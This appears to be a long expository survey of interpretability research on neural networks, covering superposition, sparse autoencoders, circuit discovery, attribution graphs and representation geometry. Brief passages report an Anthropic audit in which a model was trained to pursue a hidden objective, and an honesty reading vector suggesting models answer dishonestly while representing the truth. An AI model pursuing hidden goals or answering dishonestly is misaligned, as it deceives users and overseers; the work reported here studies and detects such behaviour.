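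Explaining a network through its neurons and the weights between them works only if each neuron has one meaning, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they have several. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, and one in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider separately. So even when researchers know some of what the neurons respond to, they can't interpret the connections. Olah and colleagues suspected that networks spread features across neurons to fit more of them in, and hoped that someone could "unfold" a network into one whose neurons each have a single meaning.

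### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that networks can store features in this way. They trained very small networks on invented data, so they knew what the features were. Each input x is a list of feature values. A feature is absent, with value 0, with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a shorter one, h, and then tries to recover the original:

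h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction the network assigns to one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, measures how far h points in each of those directions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the loss, here the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

With five features and two dimensions, the network gives the two most important features an axis each and ignores the other three if features are present most of the time. When features are sparse, meaning rarely present, it represents all five. If they are equally important and each is present 5 per cent of the time, their directions form a regular pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. The overlap between two directions of length one is the cosine of the angle between them, so each feature overlaps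 by 0.31 with its two neighbours and by −0.81 with the other two. The table gives the network's readout along each direction, before the bias b and ReLU, when the features that are present have value 1.

| Features present | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
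| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is present, ReLU removes the two large negative errors without changing the other readings, and a slightly negative bias reduces the two small positive errors. When features 1 and 3 occur together, the output is badly wrong because the strongest reading is for feature 2, which is absent. Superposition therefore works well only if such collisions are rare. If the five features occur independently, two or more appear together in about 2 per cent of inputs when each is present 5 per cent of the time, and in 81 per cent when each is present half the time.

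Without the ReLU, the errors of −0.81 would remain. Elhage and colleagues explain that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. They also trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, so a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them.

The pentagon itself is probably specific to this set-up. Elhage and colleagues doubted that the exact geometry would carry over to real networks, but expected superposition and polysemantic neurons to. *Alternative Models of Superposition*, an online post describing about 30 hours of work, reports that dozens of features fit into two dimensions if the loss counts only errors on features that are present. Its contributors are not confident in the result, but it makes sense, since the false reading of 0.62 in the table would then add nothing to the loss.

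Neurons can become polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, imagine a network with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds to one context only, the network predicts that word perfectly and guesses among three in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it responds to two contexts, the network always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition. This argument, together with failed attempts to train language models with monosemantic neurons, persuaded them to look for features in an already trained network instead.

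### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations. Suppose x is now the list of activations of a layer with 512 neurons. The encoder calculates how strongly each feature in the dictionary is active:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ).

It subtracts a fixed list of numbers b, takes a weighted sum with the weights wᵢ, adds a constant cᵢ, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. With 4,096 features, this produces 4,096 numbers, most of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as a sum of directions:

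x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₄₀₉₆d₄₀₉₆.

Each dᵢ is a list of 512 numbers, one per neuron, with a total length of one. Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to minimise

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f₄₀₉₆).

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises activity, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by scaling every f down and every d up.

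The penalty determines which of several perfect reconstructions the autoencoder learns. Suppose two neurons both have activation 1 and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The first two features at strength 1 reproduce the activations with a total penalty of 2λ. The diagonal feature alone, at strength 1.41, reproduces them with a penalty of 1.41λ, so the autoencoder uses the diagonal. This is correct if the diagonal is one feature of the network. If the axes are two separate features that often occur together, the penalty still favours merging them, and the dictionary may contain a combination that the network does not use as a unit. The penalty also makes every active feature too weak. With one active feature of true strength a, the loss is lowest at a − λ/2. Later designs avoid this, for instance by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features and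 dropping the penalty.

Bricken and colleagues chose a sparse autoencoder over more powerful methods for finding such dictionaries, partly because it is less powerful. A more powerful algorithm might find features in the activations that the network itself cannot access. The autoencoder's encoder computes only a weighted sum and a ReLU for each feature, so it is about as powerful as a layer of the network.

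### Two demonstrations by Anthropic

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on eight billion of its activation vectors, and looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 features. One of the researchers scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. The scores reflected how specific the explanation was and how well it fitted the activations and the effect on the output. Anything that scored above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. The sample was small, with 162 features and neurons in total, and only one person judged them.

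One feature responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active. The nearest single neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so nobody reading neurons one by one would have found the feature. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a dictionary containing a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with the Arabic feature's.

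To measure how much of the layer the dictionary captured, they replaced the neurons' activations with the reconstruction and ran the rest of the network. This worsened the network's predictions only 21 per cent as much as setting the whole layer to zero did. They warn against making too much of this figure, because each further gain in accuracy takes more and more features.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in public use. The researchers trained dictionaries of about one, four and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. Some features responded to the same thing in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text.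 But about 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary never became active. The dictionary also had gaps, since Claude could name every London borough when asked but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them.

They also found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which became famous when Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude with the feature turned up. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, an early online critique, objects to the name because only strong activations fit it, and most of the text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Recordings of concept cells in people have a similar weakness, since the Jennifer Aniston cell was named for the pictures that made it fire most. Bricken and colleagues had tried to avoid this by sampling evenly from weak to strong activations, and they also found that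 the weaker ones fitted their explanations less well.

### Barlow's dogmas and the sparsity loss

Barlow's second dogma combines a complete representation of the stimulus with few active neurons, and the autoencoder's loss has one term for each. The resemblance comes from earlier work in neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field described patches of natural photographs as weighted sums of small patterns, and adjusted the patterns to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the weights. One penalty they considered was the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is the same as the autoencoder's penalty because its f's are never negative. The resulting patterns looked like edges and bars at particular places and angles, much like the receptive fields of Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells. In 1997 they extended the method to dictionaries with more patterns than pixels.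 *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes the search for features in a network as equivalent to this problem.

Elhage and colleagues point out that researchers on artificial networks reverse the role of neurons in this method. For Olshausen and Field, neurons were the sparse units that described dense pixel data. In an autoencoder, the neurons are the dense data, and the sparse units are directions that run across many neurons.

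Barlow's fourth dogma adds that each of the few active neurons has a meaning of its own, about as complex as a word's. The loss guarantees only that few units are active, so an autoencoder could satisfy it perfectly with directions that no person could describe. It is therefore an empirical finding that most features have describable meanings, based on ratings like those of Bricken and colleagues. They also found some support for Barlow's last dogma, about certainty. When the Arabic feature was barely active, 25 per cent of the tokens were in Arabic script, and when its activation was above 5, 98 per cent were.

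The strongest argument for moving Barlow's idea from cells to directions is that each artificial neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can read a direction spread over 30 neurons as easily as it can read one neuron. Barlow's reasons for wanting a few meaningful active units therefore apply just as well to directions, and a network can have far more directions than neurons. On this view, Barlow was right about the form of the code, and his only mistake was to look for the units in single cells. This view also explains polysemantic neurons as neurons where several directions overlap.

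Supporters of the population doctrine could claim the same result, since a direction across many neurons is a population pattern, and an observer can learn little from any one neuron in it. The dictionary adds to their view the idea that the pattern has parts, only a few of which are active at a time. However, it gives up a claim that Barlow thought important. His units were cells, which exist whether or not anybody studies them, while dictionary features depend partly on the dictionary size and penalty strength that an analyst chooses. Some researchers also argue that certain features need several dimensions, so a single direction may not be the right shape for them.

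Bricken and colleagues had evidence that the network uses the directions. Their autoencoder was not trained on the network's output, yet removing the Arabic feature made Arabic tokens less likely. They also trained an autoencoder on a copy of the transformer with its weights shuffled, and found mostly features for single words and features they could not interpret. That control became less reassuring in 2025, when Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on randomly initialised transformers and found that automated interpretability scores were similar to those for trained transformers. A high score can therefore come mostly from patterns in the text rather than from anything the network has learned.

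### Are the dictionaries useful?

Dictionaries grew quickly after 2023. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced those activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power, so the dictionary left out much of what GPT-4 had learned. Google DeepMind also released hundreds of autoencoders that year for its open Gemma 2 models. With so many available, researchers could ask whether the features helped with anything that simpler methods could not do.

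In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a property, such as whether a sentence is true, from a model's activations. If dictionary features match concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should have an advantage over one that uses raw activations, especially when examples are scarce or unreliable. They collected 113 classification tasks and made them difficult in four ways: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. For each task they used held-out examples to choose the best probe, once from ordinary methods alone and once with dictionary probes included. Dictionary probes won on some tasks, but including them did not consistently improve results. Dictionary features also seemed good at exposing mislabelled data and spurious correlations,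 but the researchers found that ordinary probes could do that too.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in the same year when it trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of request not seen in training, where probes built on dictionary features did worse. The team said it would give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *AxBench*, a comparison published that year by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, found that simple baselines also beat autoencoders at detecting concepts and steering models.

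These results are damaging because the tests included scarce data, where the researchers expected features to help most, and that advantage did not appear. But a dictionary should often do worse than a probe, which learns from labelled examples of the concept and can use everything in the activations. The dictionary learns from unlabelled activations and discards whatever it fails to reconstruct. Its worse performance therefore shows that it is an inefficient way to find a concept that somebody has already named.

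Kenny Peng and colleagues make this reply in a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. There is some evidence that sparse autoencoders help with discovery. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and their techniques included searching a sparse autoencoder's features, testing the model's behaviour and searching the training data. Since the teams could combine methods, the exercise does not show that the autoencoder was necessary.

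The reply defends dictionaries as a tool better than it defends features as units of explanation. If features are what the network computes with, at least some human concepts that the network clearly represents should appear as one feature or a few. When a probe detects such a concept easily and the dictionary does not, either the network represents it in a form that the sparsity penalty breaks up or the dictionary has missed it. A defender can still say that the network's concepts differ from ours, but that makes the features harder to interpret, and interpretability was the reason for preferring them to neurons.

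Researchers still study both neurons and dictionaries. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) tested individual neurons in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, using hospital records with diagnostic codes as the concepts. Fewer than 1 per cent of the units responded strongly and selectively to a diagnosis. The units were coordinates of the vectors that pass from layer to layer, which probably have no privileged basis, so the low figure is unsurprising. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare interpretable features to the gnostic cells and face cells of early neuroscience. They argue that researchers in both fields were too quick to treat interpretable units as mechanisms. They add that activity can be broken down into features in more than one way, since separately trained dictionaries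 can contain different features. Anthropic has continued to use dictionaries. In 2025 its researchers mapped computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku with a related kind, in which features replace the neurons and the connections between features can be traced.

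## Circuits: explaining a network by its parts and their connections

A tap just below the kneecap stretches the thigh muscle and makes sensory fibres in it fire. In the spinal cord, these fibres excite the motor neurons that make the same muscle contract, and the leg kicks. A physiologist can explain the kick by naming these parts, saying what each one does and tracing the connections between them. Researchers who look for circuits in artificial networks hope to explain computations in the same way, an approach close to what Barack and Krakauer call the Sherringtonian view. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, trace this kind of explanation to philosophers of science, for whom a mechanism performs its function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. Researchers represent the network as a graph, with parts as nodes and the influences between them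 as edges, and look for a small subgraph that still does the task.

This definition does not specify how large a part is. Olah and his colleagues used features and the weights that connect them, while much of the early work on language models used attention heads, which are far larger.

### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Over 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The right name scored higher 99.3 per cent of the time.

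GPT-2 small has twelve attention heads in each of its twelve layers. At each token, a head computes a query and compares it with a key from every token so far. It then copies in information, called values, mostly from the tokens whose keys match best. To find the heads that mattered, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a method they call path patching. They took one head's output on a similar sentence with three unrelated names and substituted it into the original run, but only along the direct paths from that head to a chosen target. If the gap between the two names' logits shrank, those paths had carried information about which name played which role.

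With the output as the target, three heads in layers 9 and 10 stood out, which Wang and colleagues called name mover heads. At the final word, these heads attended mainly to "Mary", and they raised the score of whichever name they attended to. When the researchers passed names directly through the heads' weights, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

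The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". They traced the name movers' queries back to four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer them away from "John". These S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John", where they pick up the output of earlier heads that have detected the repetition. That output mostly carries the position of the first "John" and little information about the name itself, so it works something like a pointer to the name GPT-2 should avoid. Altering the position signal caused at least 88 per cent of the drop in performance that came from patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the names but not their positions caused less than 8 per cent.

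The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | second "John" | Find the first "John" and signal its position |
| Induction heads | second "John" | Signal the same position by way of "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | final word | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
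| Name mover heads | final word | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | final word | Lower the score of "Mary", perhaps as a hedge |
| Backup name mover heads | final word | Copy "Mary" when the name movers are disabled |

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on the unrelated-name sentences. The 26 heads in the circuit still produced 87 per cent of the full model's gap. Wang and colleagues call this ability to reproduce the model's behaviour faithfulness. A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If a network contains two identical pathways and needs only one, either will perform perfectly alone. GPT-2 has similar redundancy. Disabling all three name movers reduced the gap by only 5 per cent because the backup heads took over, which researchers call self-repair.

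They therefore added a completeness test, in which removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should have the same effect. The circuit passed when they removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. It failed when they searched for the sets of heads that would produce the largest discrepancies, which reached 87 per cent of the original gap. Testing faithfulness alone would not have revealed this. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's score, while the full circuit was off by 0.46.

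The circuit did yield a correct prediction. If GPT-2 finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, repeating both should cause more errors. Inserting the sentence "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7 to 23 per cent, while with an extra sentence about John the share was 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit. They also left GPT-2's blocks of ordinary neurons running throughout. GPT-2 cannot do the task if all the blocks after the first are disabled, so their account leaves out a good part of the computation.

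### What later work changed

Researchers now automate much of the search. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a procedure that patches the edges of a network's graph in turn and discards those that make little difference. Because large networks have many edges, a later method, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of every edge at once from the network's gradients (how fast the output changes with each activation) and keeps the highest-ranked edges.

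Circuits have also come to look less definite. Most search methods rely on patching, and Hu and colleagues point out that its results can vary with how the researcher corrupts the input and measures the effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) accepts that circuits made of components such as heads are not unique, and leaves open whether circuits made of features have the same problem. A part's role can also differ between circuits, although *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) lists among the assumptions of circuit discovery that each part performs exactly one operation. Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated sequences, but in the indirect-object circuit the output of these heads marks a position.

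In more encouraging work cited by Hu and colleagues, the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model sizes while the heads that carried it out changed. If that holds widely, the sequence of roles explains the behaviour, and which heads fill those roles is a detail of the particular model or stage of training, much as one account of the knee reflex applies to people with different nerve fibres.

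The indirect-object task remains a standard test case, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because so much is known about it. But an AI system that appears to find the task's circuit may be remembering it instead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints GPT-5's description of the circuit, which gets the main classes of heads right but wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic.

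### Attribution graphs

Attention heads are coarse parts, so researchers also tried to build circuits from dictionary features. This was difficult because a feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own non-linear response, so one feature's effect on a later one through a block of neurons depends on everything else happening in the block. In 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed using transcoders to get around this problem. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one place in a network, while a transcoder predicts a block's output from its input, using a few active features from a large dictionary. The transcoder can therefore stand in for the block.

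In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended the idea. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the output of the block there and in every later layer. Substituting these features for all the neurons gives a replacement model. With a dictionary of 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy cases.

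Half is too low for explaining any particular answer, so for each prompt they build a corrected version. They add an error term for whatever the transcoder missed, and hold the attention patterns and the network's rescaling steps at the values they had on that prompt. The output then matches the original network's exactly, and the effects of features on one another simply add. Suppose an earlier feature has activity 2 and a connection of 0.5 to a later feature, another has activity 3 and a connection of −0.2, and the error term adds 0.3. The later feature receives 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7, and each of the three terms is an edge in the attribution graph. The error terms guarantee the exact match, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right.

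Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They score each node by its influence on the output through every path, multiplying the shares along each path. If a feature supplies half the input to a second feature, which supplies 60 per cent of the input to the output, that path contributes 30 per cent. Pruning usually cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. The researchers then group the remaining features by hand, often in a graph that still has hundreds of nodes.

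*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a dictionary of 30 million features. Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer, or it could work out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas excite features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku itself, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route operates alongside a shortcut.

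The swap is good evidence that Haiku represents the state as an intermediate step, but we can infer less from it about how often such explanations are available. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as a biased sample and say that even the successes capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

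One reason for the failures is that the method holds attention fixed. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why a head attended there. Most of the work on the indirect-object circuit went into questions of this kind. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) report in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that a later extension of the method, which traces queries and keys, makes some progress but usually does not produce simple circuits.

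Cross-layer features can also hide steps. For a puzzle that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then asks about Copenhagen, a version with separate transcoders for each layer shows Copenhagen features passing activity along a seven-step path. The cross-layer version collapses this path into the first layer. That makes the graph easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it would misrepresent the network if the network does take those steps. When they disturbed the same features in the original network and in the corrected replacement, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew in later layers.

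Attribution graphs combine circuit and population explanations. Their nodes have roles and connections, like the neurons in Sherrington's account of reflexes, but each node represents a pattern across many neurons.

### Networks with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network to make its circuits easier to find. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. When each neuron has only a few connections, the network cannot easily spread a concept over many neurons.

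They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two completions, and searched for the smallest set of parts that could do each task while every other part was fixed at its average value. When sparse and dense models predicted text equally well, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. Deleting a circuit while keeping the rest of the network badly damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

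One task was to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer becomes active at any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark. This circuit is simple enough to follow from start to finish, unlike the indirect-object circuit.

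Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and checks whether the result is high enough. Suppose a nested list has two open brackets and a flat list has one. After ten tokens the averages are 0.2 and 0.1, and a cut-off of 0.15 separates them. After forty tokens the nested list averages only 0.05, so the network should misclassify it as flat. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the model makes this error on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability made it too, which suggests that they use a similar method, although they could fail on long lists for another reason.

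Making a model's weights sparser makes its circuits easier to read, but at a fixed size it also makes the model worse at predicting text. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best systems, and they had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model together with an existing dense one and learned to translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. They call these results preliminary.

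*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. For these networks, at least, a single weight, the smallest part of a network, is a reasonable unit of explanation. But training imposed that structure on them, so they are weak evidence about ordinary networks.

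### Narrow tasks and hard searches

Researchers have found most circuits on small tasks with one right answer, such as a name, a quotation mark or a state capital. Wang and colleagues defend this by comparing their work to the study of model organisms in biology, where close study of one species reveals things also found in others. Their brief look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, gives the comparison mixed support. A few heads again affected the output directly, but not all of them attended to the two names. Gao and colleagues accept that larger models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

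Even for simple tasks, finding the smallest circuit can be mathematically hard. Parts can back each other up, so a researcher may have to test combinations of them to be sure that no smaller circuit exists. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled some of them. All 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many such questions are intractable in the worst case, meaning that no method is likely to answer them efficiently for every network. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) had earlier analysed the search for the smallest set of neurons that reproduces a circuit's behaviour when the others are silenced. Approximate answers are not necessarily easier to find. Adolfi and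 van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, report a proof that the task they studied cannot be approximated efficiently either. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning borrow from each other, treats these results as a warning to both fields, because neuroscientists also look for circuits by silencing cells.

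The usual reply is that a worst-case proof covers every possible network, including ones that no training would produce, so the search might still be easy for the networks people actually use. The small circuits in sparse models are encouraging, but nobody has shown that the search is easy for trained networks in general.

A more useful reply is to set a weaker requirement than finding the smallest circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate the options with a toy network of six parts whose output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. With inputs x₁ and x₂, one part carries x₂, two each carry x₁, two are 1 if exactly one input is 1, and the last is always 0. The pairs cancel, so the output is x₂, and the part that carries x₂ is a complete circuit by itself. Adding both copies of x₁ gives a larger circuit that also works. Removing any one of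 its three parts breaks it, so a researcher who tested parts one at a time would wrongly conclude that all three were needed, even though both copies of x₁ can be removed together without harm. Other circuits can work without containing the smallest one, since one copy of x₁ and one of the parts that compare the inputs also produce x₂ together.

The weakest guarantee Hadad and colleagues consider, which they take from Adolfi and colleagues, requires only that the circuit works and contains at least one part it cannot do without. In a network of 144 parts, a binary search can find such a circuit in about eight checks. The full network works and an empty one does not, so if a researcher removes parts in a fixed order, some removal must break it. Ensuring that no single part can be removed without breaking the circuit takes a number of checks that grows with the square of the number of parts,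 or roughly 20,000 here.

Hadad and colleagues also make each check stricter. Most methods compare the circuit with the network on a sample of inputs, and a tiny change to an input can make the two disagree. Hadad and colleagues instead use software to prove that the two stay within a set tolerance of each other across a continuous range of inputs. In their experiments on image networks, the resulting circuits were far more robust than those found by sampling. Such proofs require a lot of computation, and the experiments used standard image models from verification research, not language models.

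## Population geometry and dynamics in artificial networks

Researchers who use dictionaries or circuits start by dividing a network into parts. Others start with whole activation vectors and try to explain the network by the shapes these vectors form and how they change from one layer or token to the next.

### Representation engineering

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, took this approach from Barack and Krakauer. They class research on circuits as Sherringtonian and propose a Hopfieldian alternative, which starts from patterns of activity across many neurons. They doubt that circuits could ever explain a whole network, because networks often keep working after losing an entire layer. This argument is weak, because the indirect-object circuit also survives damage when its backup heads take over.

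To find a direction for honesty, Zou and colleagues give a chat model the same response text under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest, and subtract one set of activations from the other. They repeat this for many texts and use principal component analysis to find the main direction of the differences, which they call the reading vector.

Zou and colleagues reverse the sign of every other difference before applying principal components analysis, which starts by subtracting the average. Suppose that, in a network with two units, four pairs give the differences (2, 1), (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, −1). Honesty lies along the first axis, but subtracting the average, (2, 0), leaves variation only along the second. With every other sign reversed, the average is zero and the first axis has the most variation.

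The dot product of a new activation vector and the reading vector gives an honesty score. Researchers can also steer the model with the reading vector or ablate its direction. Zou and colleagues accept that a score alone is evidence only of correlation, so they ask for experiments that change the activity, remove it, and restore it after removal.

Zou and colleagues tested a truthfulness direction on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When three sizes of Meta's Llama-2-Chat chose the answer they rated most probable, they were right 32 per cent of the time on average. Choosing by the truthfulness direction raised this to between 57 and 61 per cent, depending on the examples used to find the direction. Zou and colleagues conclude that the larger models often know the truth and answer dishonestly. The result shows that the activations contain information about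 truth that the usual scoring misses, but I think it supports less than they conclude. Many people repeat common misconceptions, so a misconception can be very probable text.

A reading vector reduces the activity of thousands of units to one number, which is the simplest possible geometry, but some concepts seem to need more than one dimension.

### Circles for days and months

Two coordinates may represent two separate features rather than one two-dimensional feature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, as with a separate direction for each breed of dog. The seven days of the week, spaced evenly around a circle, are irreducible by this definition.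 If the first coordinate is 0.62, the second must be 0.78 or −0.78, so the two are not independent.

Engels and colleagues searched for such features with sparse autoencoders. Two dictionary directions can describe a circle, but both would usually be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The dictionary therefore tends to contain many directions spread around the circle. Engels and colleagues grouped similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order, and all three ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 groups on a measure of irreducibility.

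A circle is convenient for calendar arithmetic because adding days becomes a rotation, and the step from Sunday to Monday needs no special rule. If Monday is at 0 degrees and each later day adds 51.4 degrees, Saturday is at 257 degrees. Three more days bring the total to 411, which is the same angle as 51 degrees, or Tuesday.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B, an open language model, correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. The researchers then replaced one day's position on the circle with another's and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 weekday questions and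 10 month questions correctly, so a network can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

Researchers have since found other curved codes, including one in Claude 3.5 Haiku for the number of characters in a line of text.

### Belief states

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted a shape from theory before looking for it. One of their examples is a source that endlessly repeats three steps, producing a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random. A reader who knows the rule but not the starting point has to work out which step comes next.

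| Symbols read | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random symbol is next | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, then 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, then 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

In the second row, the 0 could have come from the fixed step or a random one. The fixed step always produces a 0 and the random step does so only half the time, so the 0 is twice as likely to have come from the fixed step.

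The three probabilities in each row make up a belief state. They add up to 1, so each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Three of the rows give the same chance that the next symbol is 0, but different chances for the symbols after that. A network trained only to predict the next symbol might therefore merge them.

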